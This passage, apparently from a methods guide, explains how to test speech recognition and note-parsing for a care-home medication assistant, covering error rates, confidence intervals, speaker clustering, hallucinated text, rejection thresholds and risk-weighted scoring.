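In *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) made synthetic copies of 507 Turkish recordings and compared recognisers' error rates on the copies with their rates on real speech. They then calculated how many randomly chosen real recordings would estimate the real error rate as accurately as the synthetic set did. For the 507 copies made with one engine's stock voices, the answer was about 9.

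Cloning each speaker's voice and adding the sound of the original recording raised the best result to 122 with six recognisers, though the confidence interval was 49 to 239. With nineteen recognisers, the result was 70. Another engine's clones best reproduced which sentences were hard, but they were so easy to recognise overall that the set was worth 3. In a second collection, one stock voice was harder to recognise than the real speakers. The bias can therefore go either way, so a tester can't correct a synthetic score by adding a fixed margin.

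Tuncer and colleagues conclude that synthetic speech can be used to compare recognisers roughly but not to measure their absolute accuracy, and they want results from a small set of real recordings reported alongside. For the care assistant, synthetic speech is good enough for rerunning hundreds of known cases after an update, or for testing the scheduler, where the sound of the voice hardly matters, but it shouldn't be used to calculate the failure rate in a safety case.

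### Writing the reference outputs

Annotators should write the reference transcript from the audio before they see the recogniser's version, because a plausible error, such as a wrong "fifty", is easy to accept. Human transcribers also make mistakes, with an average error rate of 4.7% on the difficult recordings in *Back to Basics*, so two people should transcribe each critical field independently and a third should settle disagreements.

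To label the parsed fields, annotators need the time of the recording and the list of residents as well as the words. If these don't show which Mrs Ali the carer meant, the reference output is "ask". An annotator who guesses will cause a parser to be marked wrong for asking, or right for making the same guess. The reference fields determine the reference row. For retrieval, someone has to check the stored records and list every one that answers the question, including any that the search missed. The reference for the final action may allow several actions, such as asking the carer or showing the dose on a screen.

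Simple percentage agreement between annotators can hide a problem. Suppose two people decide whether each of 200 notes needs a clarifying question. They both say yes to 10 and no to 180, and they disagree on the other 10, with each saying yes to 5. They agree on 95% of notes, mostly because so few need a question. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, gives two better measures:

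- **Positive agreement** doubles the number of joint yeses and divides by all the yeses from both people: 20/30, or 67%.
- **Cohen's kappa** removes the agreement expected by chance. Each person says yes to 7.5% of notes, so chance alone would produce 86.1% agreement. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.861)/(1 − 0.861), or about 0.64.

With agreement this low, the annotators need clearer instructions before anyone uses their labels to score the assistant.

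### How many tests are enough

Dehghani and colleagues' prototype matched the right resident in all 330 transcripts when it used its best language model. The true success rate could still be below 100%, and a confidence interval gives a range for it. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals would contain the true rate.

The textbook method, the Wald interval, fails here. Its width depends on p(1 − p), where p is the observed success rate, so a perfect score gives an interval of zero width, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out. The Wilson interval avoids this. For n trials, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

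[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

When every trial succeeds, p is 1 and the lower end simplifies to n/(n + z²), or n/(n + 3.84). For 330 out of 330 this is 330/333.84, about 98.8%, so a failure rate slightly above 1% is still compatible with the perfect score. Dehghani and colleagues tested retrieval with only five queries. Even if all five had succeeded, the lower end would have been 5/8.84, about 57%, so the search could still fail four times in ten. Based on simulations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favours the Wilson interval for pass/fail results in small samples, along with a similar Bayesian one.

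A tester can also start from the claim and work back to the number of tests. If the true failure rate is f, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that f is below 1%, a clean run must have had at most a 5% chance of happening at a failure rate of 1%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

That means 299 tests without a failure. For a rate below 0.1%, the same calculation gives 2,995. This is a one-sided test, which is slightly less strict than the Wilson interval, so 330 clean results do put the upper limit on the failure rate just below 1%. The tester should choose the method before seeing the results.

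A single failure raises the number of tests required for the 1% claim from 299 to 473. Earlier passes can't be counted once the fault is repaired, because they belong to a different version.

The count also includes only the cases that the claim is about. If one note in twenty contains a "not", a tester would need about 6,000 ordinary notes to collect 299 that do, which is another reason to build the dangerous set on purpose. F1 scores need a different method because F1 is not a simple proportion. Anglin recommends adding one artificial case to each of the four cells (true and false positives, true and false negatives) and then resampling, which keeps the interval from becoming too narrow when the score is near perfect.

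### Repeated speakers and residents

All these calculations assume independent tests. Thirty notes from one carer are not independent, because a recogniser that handles her accent poorly will do so in every note. Wormald and Harrington (2026), in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features*, found that recognition accuracy varied from speaker to speaker even among thirteen men, all speakers of non-standard British English. Repeated residents' names cause the same problem. The 330 care-home transcripts covered eleven categories with three residents in each, so they included at most 33 residents, some of them many times.

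The design effect measures how much information is lost by taking repeated notes from the same speakers. It is roughly 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of notes per speaker and ρ measures how alike one speaker's results are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different speakers) to 1 (identical). Suppose ten carers dictate thirty notes each and the assistant gets all 300 right. With ρ at 0.1, the value in Anglin's simulations, the design effect is 3.9, so the 300 notes provide as much information as about 77 independent ones. A further correction for having only ten speakers reduces this to 58. The Wilson lower bound then falls from 98.7% to about 94%. The tester has to take ρ from a pilot or assume a value, because 300 successes have no variation to estimate it from.

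Resampling by speaker avoids the need for ρ. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, set out the procedure:

1. Group the utterances by speaker.
2. Draw speakers at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
3. Include all the utterances of each speaker drawn, and calculate the score.
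4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
5. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Liu and Peng simulated comparisons of two speech recognisers. With groups of 30 strongly related utterances, resampling single utterances could produce 95% confidence intervals that contained the true difference only 41% of the time. Resampling whole groups raised this to about 95%. On real recordings, it made the intervals about one and a half times as wide for conversations and twice as wide for meetings.

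Resampling doesn't work when there are no failures, because every draw also scores 100%. To fix this, Anglin adds an imaginary speaker with one success and one failure before resampling. Anglin also finds that when each person contributes around thirty items, it is more accurate to resample the items within each drawn speaker as well.

If the device doesn't record who is speaking, *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) shows how to infer groups of related utterances from the data. A care-home tester should also repeat the analysis by resident. When two methods disagree, *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models play games, reports the wider interval, which is a sensible rule.

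Test reports should give results for each speaker as well as the average. Stewart and colleagues asked a model whether children aged 5 to 10 were over 13, querying it 27 times per child across different background noises. The model got 6.1% of its answers wrong, but it gave at least one wrong answer for 67.9% of the children.

Recruiting more speakers helps more than recording the same ones for longer. With ρ still at 0.1, 300 notes from thirty carers would be equivalent to about 158 independent notes, twice the figure for 300 notes from ten carers.

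## Testing speech recognition

Testers usually score a recogniser's transcripts by word error rate, which is a reasonable guide to how much correction they need but a poor guide to how dangerous their mistakes are.

### Word error rate

A scoring program aligns the output with the reference transcript using as few changes as possible. It then counts the words that the recogniser substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

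WER = (S + D + I) / N

The reminder "Remind me to give Mrs Ali fifteen milligrams at two" has ten words, so each error adds 10%.

| Output | Error | WER | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remind me give Mrs Ali fifteen milligrams at two | "to" deleted | 10% | None |
| Remind me to give Mrs Ali fifty milligrams at two | "fifty" for "fifteen" | 10% | More than triples the dose |
| Remind me not to give Mrs Ali fifteen milligrams at two | "not" inserted | 10% | Reverses the instruction |
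| Remind me to give Mrs Ali 15 mg at 2 | "mg" for "milligrams" | 10% | None |

The last row depends on normalisation, the tidying of both texts before the comparison. Without it, "15", "mg" and "2" would count as three errors. Whisper's normaliser turns number words into digits but doesn't change units, so one error remains. Normalisation rules can matter as much as the choice of recogniser. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues, 2025) reports that one Whisper model had an error rate of 12% when punctuation, capitals and fillers such as "uh" were counted, and 6% on the same recordings when they weren't.

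For a whole test set, the tester divides the total number of errors by the total number of reference words. The result can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert any number of words.

### Error rates for critical fields

The critical-field error rate is the share of critical fields in the reference transcript that the recogniser gets wrong. A field counts as right only if every word in it is right. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) applies the same rule to names and medical terms. The tester should score each kind of field separately. The tester should also count fields that appear only in the output, because the error rate would otherwise miss an inserted "not" that is absent from the reference.

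A report on 300 reminders like Mrs Ali's might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | In the reference | Wrong, no flag | Wrong, flagged as doubtful | Right, but flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 3,000 | 150 wrong in total (5%) | | |
| Residents' names | 300 | 9 (3%) | 12 (4%) | 15 (5%) |
| Doses | 300 | 6 (2%) | 9 (3%) | 12 (4%) |
| Times | 300 | 3 (1%) | 3 (1%) | 6 (2%) |

The recogniser was required to output the dose as spoken or mark it as doubtful, so the safety claim should be checked against the "wrong, no flag" column. If the 18 errors in that column fall in 18 different reminders, 6% of reminders contain an unmarked error in a critical field, even though the recogniser got 95% of words right. The last column shows how often carers would have to answer an unnecessary question.

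Ready-made medical measures can help, but they may not cover all the words that matter. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) calculates an error rate over a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. Confusing insulin glargine with insulin lispro counts as one full error, with no credit for getting "insulin" right. On accented clinical speech, a small Whisper model got 23.0% of all words wrong but 30.8% of the medical terms. The list doesn't include residents' names or bare numbers, so transcribing "fifteen" as "fifty" wouldn't count as an error. A care home would have to add the names and numbers itself.

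A recogniser with a low word error rate can still miss more clinical phrases than one with a higher rate. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026) compares recognisers on discussions from breast cancer team meetings. Of three open models, Parakeet had the lowest word error rate (37%) but reproduced only 52% of the clinical phrases. WhisperX had the highest error rate (41%) but reproduced the most phrases (60%).

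### Does word error rate predict harm?

In *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians reviewed 298 mistranscribed patient utterances from mock GP consultations and calls after cataract surgery. They judged whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition, and whether its clinical impact was minimal or significant. Word error rate only weakly separated harmless errors from significant ones, because an error can reverse the meaning while barely changing the text, as when "there is some extra bleeding" becomes "there isn't". Measures that compare meaning did somewhat better, but none was reliable.

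Ellis and colleagues left out perfect transcripts and deliberately included very bad ones, so about half the words in an average utterance were wrong. Their result is good evidence that word error rate can't rank mistakes by severity, but it doesn't show that a recogniser with a 2% error rate is as dangerous as one with 40%.

A language model tuned to imitate the clinicians' ratings matched the agreed label in 45 of 50 test cases (95% confidence interval: 82% to 96%). The clinicians had initially agreed with each other on 79% of the full set. Such a model could help sort thousands of errors for human review, but 50 cases are too few to show that it catches rare, dangerous ones. It was also tuned to answer a question about a patient's condition, which is a different task from checking whether a dose is right.

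### Accents, age and impaired speech

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found that commercial recognisers performed worse for Black speakers in the United States than for white speakers. Developers have since built much larger systems, such as Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours of speech, but *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) concludes that scale has not closed the gap.

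The best evidence on the trend comes from *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. For each set, it compared a standard accent (mainstream US or southern British) with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The gap in error rate averaged between 9 and 26 percentage points, and it shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. Most accents will fare better than these worst cases, but safety testers should still look for them, because a carer with the worst-recognised accent will be using the device every day.

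Newer recognisers were sometimes far worse for particular speakers. On one set of simple sentences, the error rate for English speakers with a Nkore accent, from Uganda, was 65 points higher with a later system from Meta than with a version of Whisper. A supplier who swaps one recogniser for another could therefore improve the average score and still make the assistant unusable for one member of staff. The home needs to repeat the test for each accent after every change.

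There is little evidence from care homes. Pinto and Belpaeme (2025), in *Speech Recognition and LLM Performance in Elderly Care Home Conversations*, tested a robot that used Microsoft's recogniser and the language model GPT-4o. Recognition accuracy was 95% for standard French but only 45% to 56% for Dutch dialects such as West Flemish. The language model recovered the conversation after 44% to 52% of the recognition errors. That helps in a chat, but a plausible reply to a garbled sentence is unsuitable for a medication record. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) lists further difficulties, including televisions, overlapping conversations and hesitant speech.

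Age alone may affect accuracy less than illness does. The 6% that van Dijk and colleagues measured came from just over 11 minutes of speech by ten older Dutch adults talking to a chatbot. The reference transcripts were corrected versions of the same model's output, which probably makes the model look more accurate than it is. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) compared 83 older people reading commands to a voice assistant. Two Whisper models made significantly more errors for people with dementia than for those with normal cognition, but not for people with mild cognitive impairment. Quieter speech was among the features that predicted errors. The study left out people with severe impairment, some of whom couldn't finish reading the commands, so errors are likely to be more common in a dementia unit.

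*The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (2025) reports that between 2008 and 2023 the lowest reported error rates fell threefold for people with dysarthria (speech impaired by weak or poorly controlled muscles) and fivefold for other speakers. The winning entry in the competition it describes got 8.11% of words wrong.

The statement of use for Mrs Ali's reminders covers only care staff, so residents who dictate notes or ask about their own medicines would need a separate safety argument, even on the same device. Forensic speech scientists and AI safety researchers at York similarly ask for a separate safety case for each use of police transcription, in a brief announced in the University of York's *Policy brief explores safe use of speech recognition in policing* (2026).

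### Text that nobody spoke

Speech recognisers can output fluent sentences when nobody has spoken, which researchers call hallucination. Word error rate can't measure this on a silent recording because it divides by the number of words in the reference transcript, which is zero. Some scoring tools, including Behling's, skip such recordings. Testers instead use the hallucination rate, which *Calm-Whisper* (2025) defines as the share of clips without speech for which the recogniser outputs any text.

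The problem became widely known in 2024, when Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from a collection of speech by people with aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Inventions were more common in transcripts of speakers who paused for longer.

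Two years later, Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that Whisper large-v3 still output words for 26 of 42 recordings of background sound in an empty room. Another group had already trained a version of Whisper to output nothing when no one is speaking. It output words for only 7 of the 42 recordings, but recovered just 41% of short spoken phrases, compared with 70% for large-v3. A recogniser that never produced any text would score perfectly on silence, so a test has to include recordings both with and without speech. Zolkepli then trained a model on non-speech audio and spoken versions of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. This model output words for 1 of the 42 recordings and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases, but still output words for 48% of a larger set of real recordings without voices.

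A care home's supplier could build a test along these lines:

1. Record the rooms where staff will use the device while nobody is speaking, with the usual fans, trolleys, alarms and instrumental music.
2. Cut the recordings to different lengths. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, found invented text for 52% of one-second clips, 12% of ten-second clips and 62% of thirty-second clips.
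3. Count clips that produce words separately from clips that produce any output at all, even a full stop. Zolkepli warns that published rates for the same model on the same audio can differ more than tenfold depending on this choice.
4. Add the same sounds before, after and underneath real notes, and compare each transcript with the one from the clean recording. In an example from *Beyond WER* (2026), background noise added "I take Metformin", a diabetes medicine, to a patient's account of an aching ankle.
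5. Include real notes consisting only of short phrases such as "thank you" or "okay", to check that the filters don't delete them.

The tests need separate recordings of a television playing. An accurate transcript of the news contains no invented text, but the assistant still must not store it in a resident's record.

A voice activity detector, which passes on only the parts of a recording that seem to contain speech, can prevent much of this invented text. In Barański and colleagues' tests on recordings that mixed speech with other sounds, one such detector reduced the share of recordings with detected inventions from 21.3% to 0.2% and the word error rate from 104.8% to 8.0%. The detector won't filter out a television's dialogue, which is also speech.

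### Accepting and rejecting audio

A pipeline can refuse audio that is too poor to transcribe. It calculates a quality score, such as the signal-to-noise ratio, and accepts the recording if the score is above a threshold. A false accept occurs when the pipeline accepts an unusable recording, and a false reject when it refuses a usable one. Annotators need to decide beforehand which recordings are usable, for instance by checking whether a person can make out every critical field.

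Raising the threshold reduces one error and increases the other, as in this invented example with 100 unusable recordings and 400 usable notes:

| Threshold | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 of 100 (20%) | 4 of 400 (1%) |
| Medium | 8 of 100 (8%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| High | 2 of 100 (2%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |

The right threshold depends on what happens after a rejection. If the device asks the carer to repeat the note, a false reject delays her by a few seconds. If it stays silent and she walks away, the reminder never gets made. A test should therefore check that the device tells her about every rejection. Even if it does, she will probably stop using a device that rejects one note in five. The tester should choose the threshold on one set of recordings and report the false reject and false accept rates on another. The report should also give the word error rate for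 the accepted notes, which covers only the clearer speech.

Percentages can also be misleading when one kind of audio is much more common than another. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) describes a filter for speech that wakes a voice assistant by accident. With clean audio and a threshold of 0.85, an added correction step reduced false rejects from 6% to 2% but increased false accepts from 45% to 57%. The test contained 100 real requests and 1,309 accidental activations, so with the added step the filter accepted 4 more real requests and about 159 more accidental activations.

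Telling a language model to refuse unclear audio can't reliably replace a filter. In *SURE-Voice* (2026), this instruction made two speech models refuse too much clear speech and had little effect on a third. For care notes, rejecting only the doubtful part is more promising. *RAS* (2026) presents a version of Whisper that can output a placeholder for an unclear segment and transcribe the rest. The assistant could then ask, "How many milligrams for Mrs Ali?" instead of making the carer start again.

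### What lies behind one care-home speaker's scores

Carrick, Dethlefs and colleagues (2025) built the speech component of a device for care workers, described in *Speech-Controlled Smart Speaker for Accurate, Real-Time Health and Care Record Management*. They report that fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples, reduced Whisper's word error rate from 16.8% to 1.0% on accents from Britain and Ireland. In real-time use, they report an error rate of 5.1%, compared with 14.9% for the original model. A care home cannot predict its own error rate from these results.

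The 1.0% error rate comes from 894 short recordings of people reading aloud. Carrick and colleagues set these aside at random from about 30 hours of speech and trained on the rest. They also used these recordings to decide which version of the model to keep, so the score is somewhat optimistic. The random split probably put the same speakers in both sets. Half of the test recordings were of southern English accents. Only 19 were of Irish accents, and the error rate on those was 2.7%. The collection had no Nigerian, South Asian or Eastern European accents, although Carrick and colleagues point out that many British care workers have them. They don't mention normalising the text. If they didn't normalise it, part of the gain may have come from the model learning this collection's transcription style.

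The real-time figures come from one person with a northern English accent, who read 332 words from a draft research paper in an office meeting room, once for each configuration. The 5.1% error rate amounts to about 17 errors and the 14.9% rate to about 49. These rates don't count harmless differences such as "United Kingdom" for "UK". With strict scoring, they rise to 6.6% and 15.4%. The device's protections against invented text were on in both runs, so the difference in error rates reflects the fine-tuning.

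Other runs measured the effect of the protections. When the speaker paused for three seconds after each sentence and the signal-to-noise check was off, the word error rate reached 185.5%, mostly from gibberish generated during the pauses. With the check on, it was 6.0%. Another check handled recordings that ended mid-phrase. Given only "Hopefully, s-", the recogniser had output "Hopefully, something will work out", though the speaker's sentence was about something else. A recording that stopped at "fif-" could presumably become either dose. Without this check, the error rate was 57.8%.

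The checks work in that room, but the signal-to-noise check has a weakness that would soon show in a care home. The device measures background noise when it starts up, then accepts any sound with more than 50 times that power. If it starts in a quiet lounge and someone later turns on the television, it may accept the programme as signal, and it may reject a carer speaking softly beside a sleeping resident. Carrick and colleagues didn't report false accepts or false rejects, and their script was not a care note, so there is also no error rate for names or doses.

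## Testing the parsing of speech into structured fields

The parser can produce a wrong record from a perfect transcript, so it needs its own tests. Testers should separately score whether the output is well formed, whether each field is correct, and whether the whole record is correct.

### Form, fields and whole records

An output is well formed if it fits the schema, which lists the fields a record must have and the type of value each can hold. A program can check this without knowing what the carer said, but scoring the fields and the record requires a reference output.

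Speech researchers often call the fields slots. Precision is the share of the fields the parser filled in that are right. Recall is the share of the reference fields that it got right. Slot F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A wrong value lowers both precision and recall, because the parser has output something incorrect and missed the correct value, while a field wrongly left blank lowers only recall. Whole-record exact match is the share of records in which every field is correct.

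Suppose a test contains ten reminders with four fields each: resident, medicine, dose and time. Three parsers all get 36 of the 40 fields right.

| Parser | Well formed | Precision | Recall | F1 | Whole records right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leaves four doses blank | 6 of 10 | 100% | 90% | 95% | 6 of 10 |
| B gets four doses wrong | 10 of 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 6 of 10 |
| C gets all four fields of one reminder wrong | 10 of 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 9 of 10 |

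F1 doesn't separate B from C, although B produces four wrong reminders and C one. Parser A has the worst score for form, but it's probably safer than B, because the assistant can detect a blank dose and ask about it.

A model can score well on individual fields and still get many records wrong. In *LLMStructBench*, Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) asked language models to turn 995 synthetic workplace emails, such as sick-leave requests, into records. GPT-4o scored 0.96 on fields but got only 52% of the records completely right. The field score also gives partial credit for similar text, so "50 ml" would earn some credit where the reference is "15 ml", though a wrong dose should earn none.

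Exact text comparison can mark correct output as wrong. Chung (2026), in *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs*, extracted callsigns (the names that identify aircraft on the radio), commands and values from 56 air traffic transcripts. F1 was 0.955 for callsigns but 0.674 for values, and only 21 transcripts were right in every field. In one case, the scoring program marked "one four knots" wrong because the reference was "at one four knots". Chung attributes most of the shortfall to inconsistent references but doesn't count them, so it's unclear how many of the other 35 transcripts contained real extraction errors.

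A better approach is to give each field its own scoring rule, as *ExtractBench* does (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026). It requires an exact match for identifiers, allows a small tolerance for amounts and compares free text by meaning. For a care note, the resident's identifier should match exactly. The dose should match in both number and unit, after the scorer converts "fifteen millilitres" and "15 ml" to the same form.

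### What a schema check misses

A schema check catches a missing dose but not a wrong one, such as 50 ml instead of 15 ml, because 50 is a number and ml is a permitted unit.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this kind of error occurs. On written text, 18 of the 21 models tested produced output that fitted the schema more than 95% of the time, but the best model got only 83.0% of the values right. On meeting transcripts, the best result was 23.7%. One model changed an age range of "15 to 35 years" to "25 to 35", which looks just as plausible. Humans produced the transcripts, so speech recognition errors did not affect the results. The scoring was harsh, though, because it counted "USA" as wrong when the expected answer was "United States" and penalised correct items listed in a different order.

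Many suppliers' interfaces can force a model's output to fit a schema, but this does little to make the values correct. In Singh and colleagues' test of three models on the meeting transcripts, it changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. Tenckhoff and colleagues found that it could make the values worse. Across all their models, forcing the schema cut outright failures from 1,597 to 18 and missing items from 2,879 to 1,169, but wrong values and extra fields rose from 14,171 to 20,652. Some of the increase probably came from outputs that would otherwise have failed completely. Even so, the number of GPT-4o's records containing an error rose from 473 to 555. With this feature switched on, a care assistant might record fewer blank doses but more wrong ones, and it can notice only the blank ones.

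The schema must also allow the parser to output "not stated". The carer who asked for Mrs Ali's reminder never named the medicine, so the parser has no correct answer if the schema requires one. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish explicitly empty fields from absent ones, which lets them count inventions separately from omissions, and care-home testers should do the same.

Stricter rules can catch some plausible errors. In *Speaking to the Edge*, Hewitt (2026) puts a gatekeeper with fixed rules between a language model and the smart-home devices it controls. A gatekeeper for care notes could reject a dose that isn't on the resident's chart or a reminder set for the past. It would still miss a swap between two medicines that Mrs Ali takes.

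### Times, negation and requests

Testers should score the date and time that the parser settles on, because a parser can copy the word "two" correctly and still record the wrong time. Useful cases include "tomorrow" spoken at half past midnight on a night shift, "Friday" spoken on a Friday, and "after lunch". Each case needs a fixed time of speaking. Errors of exactly 12 or 24 hours are worth reporting separately, since they usually mean the parser has confused morning with afternoon or picked the wrong day. Parsers can also omit the time or attach it to the wrong thing. *Assessing Large Language Models for Structured Medical Order Extraction* (2025) describes a model that sometimes left out exact timings and that turned a blood test due in "two to three weeks" into a follow-up appointment.

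Negation is best tested with pairs of sentences, such as "Mrs Ali has had her tablet" and "Mrs Ali hasn't had her tablet". The parser should get credit only if it handles both correctly, because a parser that ignores "not" will always get one of them right. The test set should also include "refused", corrections such as "not Mrs Ali, Mrs Khan", and "don't forget to give Mrs Ali her tablet", which contains a negative but asks for the tablet to be given. The schema needs a status field with values such as given, refused and planned. Without it, both sentences in the pair produce the same record, and the parser can get a perfect score even though its records don't show any missed doses.

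A related problem is information that nobody states. Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, looked for facts missing from AI-drafted notes on 3,000 US primary-care visits. About 11% of the missing facts had been left implicit by the speakers, including symptoms that clinicians record as absent although nobody mentioned them. This figure is approximate because a language model classified the causes of the omissions. If a carer says nothing about pain, the care assistant should record "not stated" rather than "no pain".

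One sentence can also contain several requests. Suppose a carer says, "Remind me to check Mrs Ali at two and Mr Jones at three," and the parser swaps the times. If the scorer pools the values from both reminders, all four are present and the score is 100%, even though both reminders are wrong. The scorer has to pair each output record with a reference record before comparing their fields.

*Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) tests the extraction of 255 orders from 100 doctor–patient conversations. It pairs extracted orders with reference orders by the words their descriptions share, then calculates an F1 score for whether the system found the right orders, regardless of their other contents. The best of six teams scored 81.8 out of 100 on this measure, but only 66.8 on the descriptions and 29.5 on the reasons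 for the orders.

A parser can find an order and still copy the wrong drug into it, so a score for finding orders can miss errors in them. Cohen and colleagues ran a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on the same conversations, and it scored 70.1 for finding orders. Deleting parts of the conversation reduced the score to 51.3. Adding sound-alike errors, such as "Lorazepam" (a sedative) for "Losartan" (a blood pressure drug), reduced it only to 67.4, but that small drop does not show that the model recorded the right drugs.

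The test also needs notes that contain no request, such as "I reminded her at two" and "her daughter wants reminding about Sunday", to measure how often the parser invents one. The model in *Assessing Large Language Models for Structured Medical Order Extraction* produced an "email follow-up in one month" for a conversation whose reference contained only medication orders. Annotators need clear rules for what counts as a request. In an example from Corbeil and colleagues, a doctor says "let's continue with omeprazole", and the reference contains no order because the doctor didn't explicitly renew the prescription. Another annotator could reasonably have counted this as a renewal.

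### Missed and spurious reminders

To judge the risk, testers need to count missed and spurious reminders separately rather than rely on a single score, such as the care-home prototype's 89%. A missed reminder can mean a missed dose, while a spurious one may only waste a carer's time. But if a spurious reminder prompts her to give a medicine that Mrs Ali has already had, it could lead to a double dose.

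Let p be the probability that the carer asked for a reminder, M the cost of missing a real request and S the cost of a spurious reminder. Setting the reminder has an expected cost of (1 − p)S, and not setting it has an expected cost of pM. Setting it is therefore the better choice when

p > S / (S + M)

The threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, if missing a request is 20 times as bad as a spurious reminder, and 50% if the two are equally bad. The table shows the effect in an invented test with 200 notes that contain a request and 800 that don't.

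| Threshold | Missed, of 200 | Spurious, of 800 | Cost if M = 20, S = 1 | Cost if M = 1, S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 2 | 402 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 12 | 172 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 40 | 100 | 43 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 70 | 110 | 72 |

Of the four thresholds, 0.1 is best with the first set of costs and 0.5 is best with the second. A home might use the lower threshold for "check on Mrs Ali" and the higher one for "give Mrs Ali fifteen milligrams".

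The assistant can also ask the carer. If a question carries a penalty of Q and always gets the right answer, asking is the best choice when p is between Q/M and 1 − Q/S. With Q = 1, M = 50 and S = 20, the assistant should ask whenever p is between 2% and 95%. That range is too wide if carers answer "yes" without listening. Asking can also make the output worse, as it did in about 9% of the 21,309 clarifying exchanges that Cohen and colleagues simulated, often because the model rewrote a record after an answer that added no information. Testers should therefore compare every field before and after a question, including the fields it wasn't about.

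All of this depends on p being accurate. About 80% of the notes to which the parser assigns 80% should contain a real request. The parser's confidence also doesn't cover mistakes made before the text reached it. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), which deals with scanned documents, found that a language model can be highly confident about text that the scanning software has garbled, and that the scanning software's confidence is a better guide. Similarly, a parser may be almost certain about 50 ml when the recogniser's confidence in "fifty" was only 0.58.

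One way to combine the two is to use the lowest confidence found anywhere in the record. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026) takes the minimum across the fields of each page. With a threshold of 0.99, 19 of the 2,702 pages that passed were wrong. For a care note, the minimum should cover the recogniser's confidence as well as the parser's.

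If staff can't agree on costs, they can set a maximum error rate for the records that the assistant accepts without asking, as *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) does for financial documents. In either case, the final check needs a separate set of notes, as with the threshold for rejecting audio. In the land-records work, a threshold chosen to give 99% accuracy on one set gave 98.7% on the next. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds that nobody should relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. If no threshold meets the requirements, the system shouldn't run without human review.

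### Risk-weighted scoring in air traffic control

The score can also reflect how much harm each error could do. Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, using 1,000 radio messages (about 1.2 hours of speech) from ground control at Singapore's Changi Airport. They removed messages without an identifiable callsign, which are among those where a live system should ask for clarification.

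They sorted the messages into nine actions, such as taxi, hold and give way, and listed the critical slots for each. Five licensed controllers from Beijing Capital Airport rated how much it matters if a parser omits or misreads each kind of slot. The averages, scaled from 0 to 1, gave weights of 1.00 for a callsign, 0.95 for a runway, 0.30 for a radio frequency and 0.05 for a greeting. The score for one message is

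score = r × (total weight of the critical slots that are right) / (total weight of all its critical slots)

If the parser identifies the action correctly, r is 1. If it doesn't, r is 0 for a high-risk action, 0.4 for a medium-risk one and 0.8 for a low-risk one. The risk score is the average over all messages. The strict score for a message is 1 if the action and every critical slot are right, and 0 otherwise.

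An instruction to give way, for example, is a high-risk action with two critical slots, the callsign (weighted 1.00) and the other vehicle (weighted 0.65). If the parser gets only the vehicle wrong, the score is 1.00/1.65, or 0.61. If it gets only the callsign wrong, the score is 0.39, and if it misidentifies the action, the score is 0. The strict score is 0 in all three cases.

A score of 0.61 seems too high when an aircraft might give way to the wrong vehicle. Another flaw is that every message counts equally in the average, however dangerous it is. A greeting has two critical slots, callsign (weight 1.00) and controller (0.25), so a wrong callsign lowers its score by 0.80, about twice as much as the wrong vehicle does in an instruction to give way. The formula also doesn't penalise invented slots. A care home that used it would need to give dangerous notes more weight in the average and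 add a penalty for inventions, such as a dose that nobody mentioned.

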